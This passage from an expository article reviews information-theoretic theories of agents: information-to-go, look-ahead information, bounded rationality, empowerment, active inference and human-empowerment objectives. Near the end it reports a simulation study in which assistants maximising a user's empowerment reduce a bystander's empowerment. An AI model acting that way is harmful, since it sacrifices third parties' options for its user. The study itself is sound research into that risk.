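Information-to-go measures what the agent and the environment process together, as Tishby and Polani acknowledge. That is an odd quantity for an organism to try to reduce, since the environment's share, such as a stone falling predictably, uses none of the animal's brain. The uniform prior also makes the environment's term depend on how many states the modeller lists, including states the agent never visits.

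The term is lowest when the next state is completely unpredictable, so at equal reward the theory ranks an icy path above a firm one, even though walking on ice usually takes more attention.

The information sum grows without limit once an agent reaches an absorbing goal. The agent stays there and collects zero reward, so its value-to-go stays finite, but remaining for certain in one of n cells still adds log₂ n bits at every step. Tishby and Polani set the value at the goal to zero but state no matching rule for information.

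One remedy is to stop counting information at the goal. In a maze without noise, each step then adds ln n to F on top of the β from the lost reward, which is equivalent to raising β by ln n. With 100 cells β effectively rises by 4.6, so the agent would head for the goal fairly directly even at β = 0. The other remedy is to compare all policies over the same long period. The environment's total is then the same for every policy and doesn't affect the comparison, and at small β the agent wanders. The wandering in the 2011 maze fits this second remedy better, whereas *A space of goals* describes agents that stay goal-directed under tight limits on information, as expected under the first. The results at small β therefore depend on a convention that has nothing to do with the agent.

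The model's simplicity also limits the results. The agent has no memory, and only its bandwidth restricts which features of the full state it can use. The computed trade-off is therefore the best that any sensor of that bandwidth could allow, and an animal with particular eyes may do worse. Tishby and Polani expected the theory to extend to memory and sensors. They also deferred a proof that the algorithm converges; their evidence is that it settled on a single policy for every finite β they tried. One maze is little evidence for a theory of organisms, though they said they aimed to develop a framework, not a competitive algorithm.

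The result also leaves out learning. In the abstract of the talk *Information flow in sensation & action and the emergence of [reverse] hierarchies*, Tishby described it as an equilibrium account of systems that do no new learning, such as "stupid" cleaning robots.

### Counting only what the agent takes in

A narrower measure appeared in the same year. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, kept the recursion but left out the environment's term. Their look-ahead information is

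L(s) = H(A) − H(A|s) + E[L(s′)],

the drop in uncertainty about the action when the agent senses state s, plus the same quantity for all later states. Look-ahead relevant information is the least L with which the agent can reach a given level of performance.

They tested it on a frog-like agent that had to cross a grid of 40 by 17 cells from west to east. Each jump cost 1 point, or 10 if it ended in water. The agent could stay dry by crossing on a strip of land in the north or on either of two rows of lily pads. Jumps from a pad landed one cell too far north or south half the time, so the agent had to watch its position closely there. On land, several directions were usually safe.

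An agent that minimised information one step at a time used the northern land and the nearby pads equally often. An agent that looked ahead took the land whenever it could, and used 25% less information on average, 0.78 bits per jump instead of about 1.04, with no loss of reward. It did need more information in the first five steps, to steer onto the land. Minimising information-to-go would instead have favoured the pads. If the two kinds of miss are equally likely, the uncertainty of a jump from a pad lowers the environment's term by 1.5 bits compared with a jump on land.

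The advantage shrank as van Dijk and Polani relaxed the demand for performance, and at the lowest values of β, looking ahead did slightly worse than not looking ahead. The method is a heuristic, because calculating exactly how each action affects the future quickly becomes infeasible as the world gets larger. They suggest that the shortfall may arise because the heuristic is incomplete or because the algorithm stops at a local minimum. They also point out that the measure doesn't count the effort an agent needs to maintain its estimates of future information.

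In 2012 Jonathan Rubin, Ohad Shamir and Tishby also dropped the environment's term. *A space of goals* recounts that they compared the policy with a fixed default in which all actions are equally likely. By this measure, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between north and east at every step until it reaches a corner uses 1 bit per step, because it has ruled out two of the four directions. It would use 0 bits if its policy were compared with its own average behaviour instead.

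Karen Archer, Polani and their colleagues take that second view in *A space of goals*. Their Decision Information sums only the decision terms, and its prior is the policy's average behaviour across the states the agent visits before it reaches the goal. The agent has no more decisions to make at the goal, so the sum stays finite. In a 5 by 5 grid, an agent following a nearly shortest route needs 5.42 bits to get from a corner to the centre but only 1.42 bits to go back, because the walls help it stop in the corner.

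Archer and colleagues combine this information with the number of steps to define a distance between places. Another oddity is that two short trips can add up to a smaller distance than the single trip they make up, because each leg has its own goal and policy, and the measure leaves out the effort of switching between them. They plan to include that effort.

### Other theories of limited deciders

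These measures belong to a wider family of theories of bounded rationality, in which agents choose as well as they can with limited resources. The economist Christopher Sims proposed rational inattention in 2003 to explain why people react slowly and imprecisely to economic news. His agents have a limited capacity for information about the economy and decide how best to use it. Emanuel Todorov's theory of control, from the same decade, starts from a system's passive behavior, which is what it would do if left alone. The cost of control is the relative entropy between the controlled and passive transition probabilities, so a transition that could never happen passively has an infinite cost.

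In Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2013 free-energy account, an agent starts with some tendency to act, p₀(a), and shifts it to p(a|w) once it knows the state of the world w. The cost of this shift is the relative entropy between the two distributions. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, explain this cost as search. If the agent draws candidate actions from p₀ until one is acceptable, a change of 3 bits requires at least 8 candidates on average. They also show that the best p₀ across all world states is the agent's own average behaviour, which makes the average cost equal to the mutual information I(W;A), the same quantity as in relevant information.

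| Theory | What counts as the cost | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | Information about the state that reaches the decision | Optimised |
| Todorov's control costs | Change from the passive transitions | Fixed by the uncontrolled system |
| Ortega and Braun's free energy | Change from the initial tendency to act | Given in advance |
| Free energy with the best prior | Mutual information between world and action | Optimised |
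| Information-to-go | Future decisions and the environment's responses | Uniform over states, adjusted to the policy for actions |
| Look-ahead relevant information | Future intake by the agent | Adjusted to the policy |

The amount of information a habit uses depends heavily on the choice of prior. A commuter who turns left at every junction uses 1 bit each time relative to a fixed prior that gives left and right equal probability, but 0 bits relative to an optimised prior. The optimised prior leaves out the effort of forming the habit. A fixed prior suits a single decision by someone who has not had time to adapt.

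An optimised prior also explains why limited agents generalise. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, a shop's system recommends a second item to go with each purchase. The ideal item is worth 3 units, the bestseller in the right category 2.2, and the bestseller in a broader group 1.6. A system with little capacity does best with the broader recommendations, because it can then treat many purchases alike.

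### Do people compress their policies?

Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the single-step version on people in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, recruiting 200 participants online for three tasks. Participants saw one of three pictures at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward. If people limit policy complexity, I(S;A), they should favour keys they press often overall, even for pictures where those keys have no advantage.

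In one task, one picture appeared 60% of the time. For the other two pictures, participants favoured that picture's correct key over another wrong key with the same chance of reward, though the bias was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations). In another task, one key always won for all three pictures, and two of the pictures each had a second key that always won. Participants preferred the shared key, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation, and participants pressed the common key more often where it was wrong. Two rival models of learning, one with working memory, predicted none of these biases.

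People still used far more information than they needed. Anyone who always pressed the shared key would have won every time without any information about the picture. The control condition, which had a different winning key for each picture, required 1.58 bits. Yet policy complexity was only 0.2 standard deviations lower with the shared key. Participants had to discover the keys as they went, which explains some of the gap. A habit of repeating common key presses could also produce the biases, and Lai and Gershman regard such repetition as a sensible response to limited capacity.

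The pictures also appeared regardless of which key a participant pressed. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people prefer simple policies, but it does not test whether they choose actions that reduce the information they will need later. A version of van Dijk and Polani's river crossing for human players would test this.

### Recent work

Recent papers mostly use the general idea rather than the 2011 algorithm. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses information-to-go as a conceptual reference for a measure of how much a message helps predict its receiver's command, but does not run the recursion. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a study of systems that assist people, models the user as trading utility against departures from a prior policy in a single decision with no future. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient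 compression* (2026) places itself in the same family as Tishby and Polani, Ortega and Braun, and Genewein and colleagues. Its agent compresses a "support state", which includes conflicts in the evidence and how fragile the sources are.

Research on the physics of the loop makes it harder to treat bits as a stand-in for energy. In *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) calculate the most energy an agent could extract from its environment under the second law of thermodynamics. If the agent's actions don't affect what it senses, the most efficient agent predicts its next reading as well as possible, acts at random and forgets what it did. If actions do affect later readings, as in any real perception-action loop, an agent that predicts as well as possible is generally inefficient, because it has to remember its past actions and this memory can reduce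 the energy available to it.

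## What can guide an agent that has been given no task?

Relevant information and information-to-go both require a reward from outside the theory. Natural selection gives an individual little guidance about what to seek, because a single mistake can kill it. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore looked for a utility in the perception-action loop itself.

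Polani and his colleagues noticed that quite different advantages all give their holders more options. A high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, money lets people do more things, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many legal moves available. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will want can still prefer situations in which it could do a lot.

### Control as a channel

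To measure this, Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's next n actions as a message, and the sensor reading that follows the last action as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel when the world starts in a given state w:

Emp(w) = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ), with Wₜ = w.

Here S is the sensor reading, so effects that the agent can never sense do not add to its empowerment. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. In this basic version, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended the framework to agents that react to what they sense along the way, which can give them more control.

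*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that without noise, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can move in one of four directions or stay put. In an open cell, each of the five actions leads to a different position, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

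Noise lowers empowerment without removing any outcome. If an agent has two actions, and the world reverses the effect of each action one time in ten, the agent can still produce both readings. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as the capacity of the insect's light sensor, because the two channels have the same structure.

These numbers describe what the agent could do. An agent in the corner that never moves exerts no control, and one that picks among its five actions uniformly at random exerts 1.37 bits of control, since it stays where it is three times out of five. Both have an empowerment of 1.58 bits. The distribution of actions that reaches the maximum is used only to score the state, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) warns against reading it as a prediction of behaviour.

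The environment-response term in Tishby and Polani's 2011 theory is closer to the control an agent actually exerts. For an agent that senses the full state, averaging that term over its actions in state s gives

I(A;S′|s) + D,

where D is the relative entropy between the next states the policy really produces and the theory's uniform prior. The first part is the control exerted in that step, and one-step empowerment is the most it could be under any policy. Minimising information-to-go tends to reduce the control an agent exerts, whereas seeking empowerment raises the control available to it. An agent can do both, like Polani's grazing animal, which keeps capacity free for an emergency.

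### A minimum on the way in, a maximum on the way out

Relevant information and empowerment apply the same measure to opposite halves of the loop.

| | Relevant information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | From the world to the action | From the actions to a later reading |
| Optimisation | The least information that achieves a given performance | The most information the actions could carry |
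| What the modeller supplies | A utility and a distribution of states | A starting state, sensors and a horizon n |
| Effect of always acting the same way | The information used is zero | None |

The two can rank the same place very differently. In Polani's grid, the walls make the corner an easier goal than the centre but a poor starting point for reaching anywhere else.

Anyone who has specified an agent and its world can calculate the agent's empowerment using the shared framework of causal networks, mutual information and channel capacity. The mathematics does not imply that agents should seek high empowerment, or that they do. Salge and colleagues list such claims separately as three hypotheses: organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, evolution increases the empowerment of organisms, and empowerment might be a useful motive for artificial agents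 across many tasks. They say the work so far is not conclusive for any of the three.

### Boxes, poles, sensors and a robot dog

The first experiments tested whether places with high empowerment are also places that a person would find notable. On an endless grid, an agent that senses its position can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could not move, empowerment near the box fell to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box put up to three cells out of reach. Near a box that the agent could push, empowerment instead rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was again the same everywhere.

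In a maze of 100 cells, the cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells. An agent could therefore find central places by looking only a few steps ahead. This can't hold in general, since the agent can't detect a box, or a different kind of terrain, beyond its horizon.

*Keep Your Options Open* next examined a standard control problem, a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, with the pole's final angle as the only sensor reading. They did not instruct the agent to balance the pole. For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright, and it drops to zero once the pole leans so far that it will fall whatever the agent does.

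A controller that always chose the push leading to the more empowered state kept the pole balanced. This is a simple kind of homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep variables such as body temperature steady. A pole that leans but is already swinging back up has about 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the controller cannot reach such states. Klyubin and colleagues gave the controller no target angle, but they did choose the angle as what it sensed. The choice of sensor can decide whether an object matters at all, as the example of the invisible box shows.

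They then used empowerment to evolve a sensor. An agent lived on a grid with a signal source whose strength fell with the square of the distance. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body and reported which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary search added and removed detectors to maximise four-step empowerment, minus 0.001 for each detector. When the agent started within 11 cells of the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that roughly showed its position relative to the source. When it started 12 or more cells away, they were thin arcs that showed only the direction. Arcs already existed in the populations evolved at shorter distances, but clusters outperformed them there, so a gradual increase in starting distance produced a sudden change in the best kind of sensor.

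This supports Polani's conjecture that information could guide the evolution of sensors, but only as a possibility. The search selected for empowerment directly, so it could not show whether natural selection would increase empowerment. Salge and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to evolve agents for some other objective and check whether their empowerment increases.

The last experiment used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. During some periods the experimenters placed a book in front of the robot, which changed how the tilt affected the reading. After 1,000 movements, they searched for automata with two internal states whose only inputs were the robot's actions and sensor readings. They selected the automata for which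 knowing the state most increased the robot's empowerment.

Where knowing about the book would have raised empowerment appreciably, the search tended to find an automaton that achieved nearly the same gain. The automaton's state then reflected whether the book was there, although the robot had not been told about it. This was fairly easy in this setting because only the book changed and the automaton had two states. Still, the result gives a precise sense in which a feature of the world can matter to an agent, by changing how the agent's actions affect its own sensors.

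### Models, horizons and useless options

An agent that has tried only a few actions can't calculate empowerment from its past behaviour alone, because it needs to know what would happen if it acted differently from the same starting point. *Keep Your Options Open* acknowledges that most of its experiments relied on a world model in which one could reset the agent and try again. The AIBO could do without such a model only because the two-second pauses kept each movement from affecting the next. Capdepuy proposed rules for learning a model from few samples.

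An agent with a wrong model will also misjudge its options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the control an environment allows in principle, the control an agent believes it has, and what the agent can actually do once its preferences limit its actions. A prisoner who wrongly thinks the door is locked has less control in his own estimation than his environment allows, and empowerment gives him no particular reason to try the handle. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed for exploration, and recommend it as a complement to measures of curiosity.

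Computation is a more practical obstacle. Five actions give almost 9.8 million ten-step sequences, although on open ground these end in only 221 different cells. One shortcut, which Salge and colleagues call impoverished empowerment, keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and extends those. For continuous systems, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes an approximation that treats the actions' effect as linear with Gaussian noise, which makes the capacity much easier to compute.

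Organisms may not need to calculate empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* considers it unlikely that any animal does, and suggests that evolution could instead build the advantages of having options into ordinary drives such as hunger or the avoidance of pain. This answers the objection about computation, but it makes the biological claim harder to test, because an animal that eats when it is hungry would behave much the same even if empowerment had played no part in its evolution.

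The horizon n is a harder problem because it changes which states score well. With one step, a cell in a tiny closed room can score as well as one in an open field. With 100 steps in the 100-cell maze, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so each has the same empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the measure gives no guidance. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that can do and know everything see no differences worth acting on.

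Klyubin and colleagues use the horizon to explain how an agent that wants options could commit itself to something. A predator that chases prey uses time and energy and has fewer options for a while, but a meal prolongs its life and gives it more options later. This explanation is reasonable for hunting, but a researcher who can choose the horizon after watching the animal can explain resting with a short horizon and hunting with a long one. Testing the hypothesis would require fixing the horizon in advance, perhaps from how far ahead the animal can be shown to plan in other tasks.

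Empowerment also counts options regardless of their worth. The second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, gives the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness. If seeing requires resources, selection for empowerment removes the animal's eyes. But if the animal can produce a flash of light, it keeps both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash is useful.

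The reply in *Keep Your Options Open* is that an empowered state is a good place to wait for a goal. If someone wants the pole to fall to the right, that is easy to arrange from the upright position, while a fallen pole can't be raised again. One can make this exact in a world without noise. Suppose a goal is about to appear, that it is equally likely to be any of N readings, and that the agent will have n steps to produce it. Its chance of success is then

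2^Emp / N.

With one step, an agent in the corner is three fifths as likely to be able to reach the goal as an agent in an open cell. Under these assumptions, maximising empowerment is the best preparation. The assumption that all sensor readings are equally likely to be the goal is weak. A desert animal needs one water hole far more often than it needs any particular patch of sand, so it should stay near the water even if it could reach more places from elsewhere.

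### Adding a goal

An agent that already has a goal can't rely on empowerment alone. Salge and colleagues point out that maximising empowerment will not lead an agent to a goal where empowerment is low, and a goal in a corner is one example. In 2020, Catenacci Volpi and Polani proposed goal-directed empowerment, in which an agent also tries to keep its options open on its way to a goal. This makes sense if the route might be blocked or the goal might change. Given two routes of the same length, the agent would prefer open ground to a narrow corridor.

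When reward and empowerment conflict, someone has to decide how much reward a bit of empowerment is worth. Suppose the agent maximizes a simple weighted sum of the two, and each step in the corner earns one unit of reward while a step in an open cell earns nothing. The corner has 0.74 bits less one-step empowerment than an open cell, so the agent will give up the reward if each bit counts for more than about 1.36 units. Empowerment alone doesn't determine this weight, so combining it with reward brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid.

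### Other drives without tasks

Empowerment is one of the measures that researchers call intrinsic motivations, because they need no reward from outside. Another is predictive information, the mutual information between an agent's past and its future. An agent that maximises it seeks varied but predictable experiences. A train passenger watching a regular pattern of fields and villages may have plenty of predictive information about the view, but has no empowerment over it. Unlike predictive information, empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, only on its body and surroundings.

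Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, combines perception and action in one process. The agent minimises a quantity called variational free energy, and it chooses actions by their expected free energy, which depends on its beliefs about what the actions will lead to. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), by Biehl, Guckelsberger, Polani and colleagues, separates the parts of this process. It shows that one can keep the same methods for forming beliefs and choosing actions but replace expected free energy with empowerment or predictive information.

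So evidence for the machinery isn't automatically evidence for the objective. Even if neuroscientists found that brains update their beliefs as active inference describes, those brains could still be pursuing any of these objectives. To tell which one, researchers would need situations where different objectives would lead to different actions, such as a choice between a predictable place and one that offers more control.

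However, the objectives may often agree. *Active Inference* reports that an agent's own estimate of its empowerment rises as it explores to minimise free energy, and concludes that empowerment doesn't need to be a separate objective. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) object that none of the three approaches explicitly includes the energy an agent spends. The "free energy" in active inference is a measure of information, not the thermodynamic quantity. This gap is notable because Polani's approach began with the idea that information takes resources to acquire.

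### Other people's options

Agents that share a world can also affect each other's empowerment. Capdepuy found that when each agent maximises its own empowerment, they may compete or cooperate, depending on the situation. An agent could instead try to increase another agent's empowerment. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed that robots should protect human empowerment, which would not require the robots to know what people want.

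*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest test with people so far. The researchers trained a language model to complete a programmer's code only as far as the text was predictable, and to leave the real decisions to the programmer. Of 18 participants, 78% preferred it to a model without this training that was limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained model's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. The training used predictability as a rough stand-in for empowerment, so the study mainly shows that people like assistants that stop early.

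An assistant that helps one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that maximised a user's empowerment on small grids. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, these assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistants' abilities. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. When they added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, the bystander gained empowerment in about half of the layouts where it had previously lost it, but the user earned less reward.

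Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity isn't a clear measure of whether people can reach their goals. Their alternative combines a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals and gives priority to the people with the least power. They derive its properties mathematically and leave experiments to a companion paper.
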